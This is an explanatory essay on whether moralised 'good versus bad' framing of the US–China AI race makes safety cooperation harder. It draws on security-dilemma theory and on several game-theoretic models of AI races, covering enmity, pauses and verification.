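# Good-versus-Bad Stories about Dangerous Technology and Their Effect on Cooperation over AI Safety

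## What it means to tell a technology race as good against bad

Good-versus-bad framing describes a technology race as a contest between a morally good side and a morally bad one, in which who wins matters more than how safely anyone builds. In debates about artificial intelligence, the good side is usually the United States and its allies, and the bad side is the Chinese government. Critics think this framing makes both countries rush and makes safety agreements harder to reach. People who use it tend to answer that the rivalry and the difference between the governments are real, however anyone describes them.

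On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025) reported the ad's full message: "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." A code on the page linked to a longer letter that Scale AI published.

The letter supplies most of the details missing from the slogan. America and "the Chinese government" are competing for leadership in "a new kind of technological arms race". Wang warned that the country risked "falling and staying behind", so a lost lead might stay lost. He mostly urged speed, asking Trump to begin five steps within a hundred days, including more spending on computing power and data, and new energy supply. The fifth step differs somewhat from the rest because it calls for tests of the most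 capable models and for national testing standards. Wang told Semafor, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

Neither the advertisement nor the letter contains a moral argument. Wang wrote of "adversaries" and left readers to infer the moral contrast. He made it explicit in April, before a committee of the House of Representatives. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) recalled seeing the Chinese Communist Party use AI to "surveil and suppress their population", and he contrasted China's "Authoritarian way of government" with "our democratic values".

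In between, in February, Wang appeared at a conference in Doha, where his interviewer, Felix Salmon of the news outlet Axios, asked the audience to vote on the slogan by show of hands. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported that fewer than six people agreed with it and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. (*America's AI war* (2025), a piece hostile to Wang from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, counted two in agreement.) A show of hands at a trade event is a poor poll, but most of the audience belonged to neither side, and Wang was telling them that nearly every country would end up building on American or Chinese technology, with the "ideologies" of one or the other built into it.

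### Three claims in one slogan

"America must win the AI war" combines three claims: that there is a race, that only one side can win it, and that one side is good and the other bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes all three in a few lines of *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He describes a race, a "decisive economic and military advantage" for whoever builds superintelligence, and a free world whose survival depends on staying ahead of authoritarian powers. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

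A technology race may have no final winner. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, accepts that the United States and China compete but sees no clear end point and no prize for coming first. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that this is because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later, since competitors could tell from the release alone that the idea worked. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the favourite model among users of one popular coding tool changed nearly every month in 2025.

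Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a large one, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. Much of the "only one can win" claim depends on whether that forecast is right.

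The prize could also be real and winner-take-all while only one side is pursuing it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues roughly this about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system able to match people at most mental work. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Wang and Transformer also read a 2017 Chinese state plan differently. Wang cited it when telling Congress that China planned "to dominate AI by 2030", while Transformer describes its goal as becoming *a* world leader by that year.

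Framing a situation as a race can also remove cooperation from the list of options without any moral language. In 1903 a British army officer wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. He ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and cancel each other out at great expense. He didn't describe Russia as wicked, but he never listed the case in which neither side builds, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out when he reprinted the passage.

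Someone can also make the moral judgement without seeing a race. They may think a government represses its people, but that judgement is about police and censors, and facts about chips will not change it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, comes close to this position. She believes AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage in it, but argues that us-against-them talk is a bad way to stop them from gaining it.

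"Race framing" covers only the idea of a race with a single winner. If an experiment finds that this framing makes people less cautious, it does not show the effect of also portraying the rival as evil.

### Arms races and the spiral of fear

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds capability because the other does. A contest is zero-sum when every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, which leaves them nothing to bargain over. Competition over AI is not zero-sum, although people often speak of it that way. An accident could hurt both countries, so they share at least an interest in preventing one.

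Two states can also arm against each other when neither wants a fight. In the standard account, from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid German coasts and cut off German colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain, a view Jervis considers partly right.

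The process becomes a spiral when each side's reaction provokes another. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes three cases that look alike from outside. The first, which he calls tragedy, involves no mistake, because a state knows its defences threaten a neighbour and sees no other way to be safe. In the second, leaders wrongly expect threats to make the other side give in, and answer each failure with a bigger threat. In the third, leaders do not realise that they are frightening anyone, so the other side's reaction looks unprovoked. His example of this is the American advance towards the Yalu river in Korea in 1950, when Washington failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping American troops away from its border.

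People who tell a race as good against bad often miss that the other side may be afraid of them. If they are sure they are good, they conclude that nobody innocent has reason to fear them and that anyone who objects to their weapons must be planning something. The political scientist Robert Jervis found this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A senator agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this view, Soviet alarm could only be evidence of Soviet guilt. Herbert Butterfield's *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) argues that people in the middle of a war have the same blindness. They see good men fighting bad, and it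 takes later historians to recover the fear on both sides.

But sometimes the other side does have hostile plans. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to suspect spirals, and they mistook Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but because Germany was not, it "helped destroy Europe". A teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare places this kind of error under the "deterrence model", which it presents as the opposite of the spiral model. People can know about spirals and still be unable to tell which situation they are in.

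A moral ranking does change how bad losing seems. Writers on AI races use the word "enmity" for how bad a competitor thinks a rival's safe success would be, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), and some have built it into equations. Vice President JD Vance expressed enmity close to 1 when he worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Jervis similarly argued that the security dilemma is weaker the less a state would suffer under its rival's control, so he expected extreme differences in ideology to make conflict worse.

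High enmity threatens safety because safety work can take time. A developer that spends a month testing a model and repairing a fault gives its competitors a month to catch up or pull ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that without the idea of a race, companies would balance caution against profit more carefully, if only to avoid lawsuits, and that the race either pressures them to cut corners or gives them a good excuse to. They don't measure this effect, and some safety work pays for itself because customers dislike unreliable products. But officials do argue for speed over caution. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

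### Two small games

How much harm fear does depends on what each side would do without it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful or to race. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, cooperating is each side's best choice provided it expects the other to cooperate:

| Assurance game | B is careful | B races |
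|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A does best by being careful too (5 against 3). If B races, A does best by racing (2 against 0). So the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither player gains by changing only its own choice: both are careful, or both race. Which one they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. Being careful then gives A an average payoff of 5*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. A therefore does better on average by being careful when *p* is above one half.

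In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual care to mutual racing. Changing one number, the reward for racing alone, from 3 to 6 is enough to produce it:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A races even if it is certain that B will be careful, because 6 is more than 5. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 5.

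The claims in Wang's slogan change different payoffs in these tables. "Only one side can win" raises the reward for racing alone, and if people believe it strongly enough, it turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. "The other side is bad" makes it worse to be careful and lose. If that payoff in the assurance game falls from 0 to −4, A must be more than three-quarters sure that B will be careful, rather than more than half sure, even though B has not changed. The moral claim probably also lowers *p*, since few people expect restraint from those they consider bad. Saying it aloud may do further damage. Jervis observes that in the stag hunt, a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to fear that he will desert, and so more likely to desert themselves.

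The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma also call for different remedies. Verification means ways of checking that the other side keeps an agreement without having to trust it. In the assurance game, verification may be enough, because evidence that B is being careful gives A a reason to be careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same evidence only shows A that it can gain by racing alone, so getting caught has to carry a penalty. If a side that inspectors catch racing alone loses 2, its payoff falls from 6 to 4, which restores the assurance game. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, and Jervis suggests splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that a single betrayal gains little. He adds that even perfect inspection cannot rule out a later change of intentions.

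### Who the sides are, and what the evidence has to show

States are the most visible sides, but companies and camps of opinion can be sides too. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. People who want AI developed faster and people who want it developed slower can think as badly of each other as rival governments do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, invites readers to consider which AI "camp or tribe" they belong to before it calls on the "Free World" to win the race.

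The levels overlap. Werner noticed that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "we" in a newspaper article to include both himself and the United States, which made the company's interests hard to tell apart from the nation's. Wang's company sells AI services to the Pentagon, so he had a commercial stake in the war he said America must win, though he could still be right about China.

Whether this framing does harm depends partly on whether it causes hostility or reflects hostility that already existed. Arbel and Tokson take the strong causal view that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma because each country reads the other's investment as a threat. Werner describes a similar loop. Transformer offers a single second-hand remark from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the White House's AI plan, about a race for "global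 dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The effects of hostile language are also hard to separate from those of hostile policy. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese planners could have been reacting to those restrictions rather than to American speeches. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the opposite case, that democracies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. If that is right, hostile language may mostly describe a real danger. Testing whether the language itself affects cooperation requires cases where the wording changes while the facts stay the same, or where the wording changes first.

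The games suggest that hostility, whatever its source, can reduce safety by making care look like surrender. It could conceivably improve safety in places, since a developer afraid of Chinese spies has a reason to guard its models well. Jervis also notes that a state with a wide margin can wait to see what its rival does. A frightened country might build such a margin and use it to be cautious, or it might keep racing. In the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on that weapon. Despite the American advantage, supporters held that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the weapon first.

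## What mathematical models say about hostility and safety

A hostile story about a rival can affect a technology race by changing what each side expects the other to do, or what each side stands to win and lose. The assurance game between developers A and B illustrates the first route, through beliefs. A is careful only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. If A puts that chance at 60%, then lowers it to 40% after hearing a speech about B's wickedness, A will race, even though every payoff is the same and B may be as careful as ever.

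A story that works through payoffs changes the numbers in the table. The reward for racing alone was 3 in the assurance game and 6 in the prisoner's dilemma. If that reward is 4, A has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will take care before taking care is worth the risk, and if it is 5, A has to be certain. A story that makes victory sound slightly better can therefore end cooperation between sides that trust each other only moderately.

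Researchers have since built larger models, in which developers choose how much safety to give up and sometimes watch each other over time. Most work on hostility represents it in the payoffs, by assigning a number to how much a side minds losing and calculating the effect on safety.

### The Armstrong model

The 0-to-1 scale of enmity comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

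A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is 0.5, the largest possible lead in capability is worth half as much as abandoning all precautions.

In an example with two teams, *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 0.5, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper suggests that this is close to real AI research, where teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Both teams start at total safety (*s* = 1). If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, or two percentage points. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, which is 0.5 here. The cut therefore produces an expected gain of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.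 It also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where this team wins, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team has the same reason to cut its own safety.

A team stops benefiting from safety cuts once safety has fallen to 0.5. At that level, a rival's victory would probably bring a disaster half the time, so beating the rival is worth only 0.25, and the gain from cutting safety by a further 0.01 equals the loss. In general, the gain equals the loss when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* is less than *en*, and 0 otherwise.

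Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, *e*. To draw level, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. Its payoff would be *s* − Δ if it won that way and *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The runner-up is content to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.1, the leader can choose total safety.

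Averaging over all possible leads gives the public-information column below. All the figures use *μ* = 0.5.

| Enmity | Two teams, no information | Two teams, public information | Five teams, no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 90% |

Nobody knows the real value of *μ*, so these figures are not forecasts. If *μ* were 2, two teams with no information would take every precaution even at enmity 1. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. With two uninformed teams, enmity has no effect until it reaches 0.25. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 50 percentage points to the danger, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 25. If this pattern is roughly right, hostile talk does more damage between rivals who are only starting to dislike each other than between rivals who are already deeply hostile.

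However, "enmity" in this model is how much a team prefers winning to seeing someone else win, whether from hatred or any other motive, so a company that only wants the profits for itself also has a high *e*. At zero enmity, a team has no preference about who builds the AI. A moral story about the rival could change one part of *e* and leave the commercial part as it was. The model also assumes that the first AI will be transformative and that one team will get it, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when people stop believing in a race with one winner.

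"Racing to the Precipice" leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. This omission matters because some of the strongest good-versus-bad stories come close to presenting defeat as worse than catastrophe. For the range it does cover, the paper argues that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommends building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

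Their more surprising conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous, because two teams that discover they are close together have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. But a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

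### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states can delay using a dangerous technology until they understand it better. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each state loses 1 in a disaster, with *e* always below 1. The paper is a working draft marked preliminary.

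Most changes to this race can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on other conditions. Greater enmity is an exception because it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain can live with America having it, so it would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build one first, but Russia might.

The most dangerous player in the model is a state that is behind but still has a chance. It is like a runner slightly behind the leader, who can win only by cutting the corner, whereas a runner far behind gives up and one level with the leader can win without cheating. Whether the laggard takes the risk depends on its enmity toward the leader multiplied by how well its cruder technology works. It waits if its technology is hopeless, however much it hates the leader, or if its technology is good but it doesn't much mind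 losing. When both enmity and capability are high, the laggard gambles, and the leader may then take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

The public-information version of Armstrong's model leads to a similar conclusion. Every team in the model has the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity enters the calculation of the leader's safety level. A leader with no enmity towards its rival would still have to cut safety if the rival's enmity were high. So if a good-versus-bad story told in the leading country does harm, much of that harm may come from how people in the trailing country react to it.

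Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. They vary the chance that each deployment of a state's most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, both states hold off while the gap lasts. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds off. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment would be safer.

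This happens more readily when enmity is low, because friendly rivals are holding back and a modest safety improvement can tempt them to stop doing so. Bitter rivals are often using their most dangerous versions already, so making those versions safer lowers the risk without prompting riskier choices. Total risk is still never lower at higher enmity, so this doesn't count in favour of hostility.

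Where the model has several equilibria, the reported results are for the safest one, so they describe the best case. The best and worst cases are furthest apart when the temptation to cut corners is neither very weak nor very strong. In that range, each state avoids cutting corners only if it expects the other to do the same, so beliefs affect the outcome even though the model is otherwise concerned with payoffs.

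### Dangerous races between players who feel nothing

An unsafe race doesn't require hostility. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well. A hundred simulated developers meet in pairs and race over a number of rounds for a large final prize. Safe players move at speed 1 and receive a lower payoff in each round because of their precautions. Unsafe players avoid this loss and move at a faster speed *s*, but run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The model includes no hostility between players, and no concern for how others do.

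When the finish is near and the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, a group in which everyone is unsafe gets the prize *s* times as fast but keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better if everyone is safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, while two safe players split it.

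At a speed of 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the players would be better off if they were safe, but they drift into unsafe behavior. Above 78%, the danger alone makes them careful. Below 33%, the group also benefits from accepting the risk in exchange for speed, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there would do harm. This last result depends on which harms the model counts. In its basic form, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, although they report that their conclusions hold when they spread the damage across the players in the race.

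The results also depend on the distance to the finish. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe players take over when the prize is close. When it is very far away, safe players take over, along with players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Race framing with no moral content could therefore lead developers to start cutting corners, without thinking any worse of each other, if it convinces them that the decisive moment is only a few years away.

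### When firms can agree to slow down without a treaty

Two papers from 2026 model whether restraint can survive when everyone is selfish. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is about companies. It came shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In the model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pause) to 1 (race). The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below that level. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

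A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on how these compare with the danger of racing, which the authors summarise in one number, the effective hazard. Set *α* to 2, *β* to 1 and *g* to one half:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is too profitable, and the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
- If it is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.
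- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would prefer pacing.

In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with the hazard at 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader believes its rival will always race, slowing down until the rival catches up earns it 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for continuing to race, so racing is better by about 1.5%. If the leader believes the rival will join it at the safe pace, slowing down leads to lasting safety and higher profits for both. A story that persuades the leader its rival would never show restraint could therefore lead it to race instead of slowing down, even if the technology and the market had not changed.

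The model has no enmity term. Its closest equivalent is *β*, which sets how much each firm's progress hurts the other, and it behaves differently from what the earlier models would suggest. If the danger jumps to a constant level as soon as capability passes the safe line, raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.5 to 0.25. Firms that hurt each other more find it easier to slow down, because most of their gains in a joint race cancel out and they give up little by stopping. In Armstrong's race, someone always finishes first, so slowing down together doesn't make either team less likely to lose. Stafford and colleagues' finding that enmity never helps therefore applies to hostility in which a side minds its rival's victory, and doesn't necessarily carry over to companies taking each other's customers.

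In a second version, a firm's new model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. This makes pacing harder, because a firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead before its rival can react. If safe capability rises at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for a year, the racing firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. When the danger is moderate and its ceiling is low enough, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms' internal models be tracked by outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

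The apparent conflict between this result and Armstrong's warning about information arises because information plays a different role in each model. Armstrong's teams learn how close they are and then make one irreversible choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to a breach by racing. Hostile rivals tend to keep secrets, so in a long contest hostility could make cheating harder to detect, in addition to making it more attractive.

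### When self-interest supports a pause between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for states. It answers critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking) is hopeless because each country gains by breaking it. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, the risk is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* depends partly on hostility, and also on how much of the benefit spills over to the loser and how quickly the winner can turn AI into military power. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than anything they could win.

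Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. (A state that races alone then wins about 82% of the time.)

| Winner's advantage | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Each state pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
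| 0.7 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |

The left-hand range is a prisoner's dilemma, and the middle one is an assurance game, called the "world of trust" in the paper. When one state is ahead, in another range the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, much like the gambling laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

On Armstrong's scale, enmity in this model is *W*/(1 + *C*), where *W* is how much losing lowers a state's payoff and 1 + *C* is the difference in payoff between a safe win and a catastrophe. For equal states, a mutual pause can hold when enmity is below about 0.39, and neither state needs to trust the other when it is below about 0.10. Enmity can fall because a state thinks better of its rival or because it becomes more afraid of the technology, so a government could come to favour a pause while still believing that its rival is wicked. Uncertainty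 about the technology also helps. If the model's uncertainty term doubles, racing alone wins only about 68% of the time, and a mutual pause can survive enmity of up to about 0.57.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. This argument is the weakest part of the paper. The evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, and very little of it concerns what Chinese leaders believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition that the paper defends. The claim that the real world is moving towards the right-hand side of the table depends on this argument about governments, but the mathematics doesn't.

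In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a reason to expect movement in that direction. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control over the AI, and undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins.

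In the prisoner's dilemma table, though, the effect of the danger depends on which payoff it lowers. If it lowers only the payoff for racing together, say from 2 to −1, A still prefers to race against a careful B, because racing alone yields 6 and mutual care yields 5. For A to prefer care, the danger must lower the payoff for racing alone to below 5. War is mostly a danger when both states race, but loss of control could also harm a state that races alone, so much of the argument for restraint depends on how likely that is.

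### Enmity as an input

These results all depend on numbers the modellers chose. Armstrong and colleagues set enmity at 0.5 or 1 and work out what follows, but their equations don't explain how a team came to have that level of enmity or what would change it. So although the models can show that more enmity would usually make a race less safe, they don't establish that calling a rival evil produces more enmity.

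The models also don't show how large a change in enmity would have to be to affect safety. In the two-team case without information, a campaign that moved enmity from 0.1 to 0.2 would have no effect on safety, while one that moved it from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the risk of disaster from zero to one half. The enmity that matters is that of the people who decide how long to test an AI model or whether to sign an agreement, and a slogan could stir up voters without changing these people's minds.

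The equations also give the same *e* to a leader who correctly sees that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster and to one who has been misled by propaganda, so both cut safety by the same amount. Whether an accurate view of the rival would justify the risk is a moral question. The equations can't show whether words can change enmity or trust, but researchers have begun to test this by having volunteers play similar races in the laboratory.

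## The argument that the better side must get there first

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI agree that racing is dangerous. They think losing to an authoritarian government would be worse. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI, whatever any one country decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain power over everyone else and keep it.
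3. Democracies would use that power better than authoritarian governments would.
4. Democracies should therefore build it first.

Three well-known versions of this argument appeared between June and October 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came first, in June. In July, Sam Altman published a Washington Post article titled "A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one". In October, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991", apparently a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman count all three men as supporters of an American-led project comparable to the Manhattan Project. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy the "entente", a diplomatic word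 for an understanding between friendly states.

Amodei still held most of these views in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked AI companies to slow down, but warned that not building the technology might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also claimed that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes him as caught between two worries, that moving too fast makes AI less safe and that moving too slowly could let China catch up.

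Supporters of racing also answer the objection that speed leaves no time for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could "cash in" part of it by spending some months on safety when the most dangerous systems arrive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and then criticises a second answer, that safety researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them as assistants. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

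The argument has a selfish form and a moral form. In the selfish form, a state races because it would be unsafe under a rival's power. Donald Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI wins" relies only on this form, and a Chinese official could use the same slogan. The moral form adds that an American victory would be better for the world, including people who are neither American nor Chinese. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly attack the selfish form because it requires fewer assumptions, but they think their objections also defeat the moral one.

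### Whether it is coming anyway

Tegmark describes a camp of AI safety researchers who want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically say that "superintelligence is inevitable because of X" and conclude that their own group should be the one to build it. That group may be a company or a country. If several groups reason this way, all of them race, and each can cite the others as evidence that the technology was coming anyway.

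Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the United States and China were not racing to AGI at the time of writing, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

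This is decent evidence about what governments have been doing, but it only partly rebuts the first premise. Companies could build the technology without any government racing, and a government that isn't racing today could start next year.

How China would respond to American restraint matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the payoff for racing together to 1, because of the dangers, and for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting power. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races, but a state whose rival races still does better by racing too (1 against 0). On these numbers alone, a state with any doubt about its rival should race.

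The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that a state can influence its rival. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too, and if the United States holds back, it can still use negotiation or deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. Supporters of racing could reply that restraint would only give China time to catch up.

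Katzke and Futerman choose numbers that make restraint much easier. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. In this assurance game, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. Most of the difference between the two papers comes from the payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set far below the payoff for mutual restraint because they think a lone racer would still be in great danger.

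### Whether a lead would last

The second premise says that the first country to build powerful AI would dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement would be enough. A country at level 30 on some scale of AI ability might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A fifteen-level lead would be hard to gain, partly because the country behind could steal the leader's models. They rate AI companies' computer security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can stop the best-equipped state spies. The country behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten to bomb them.

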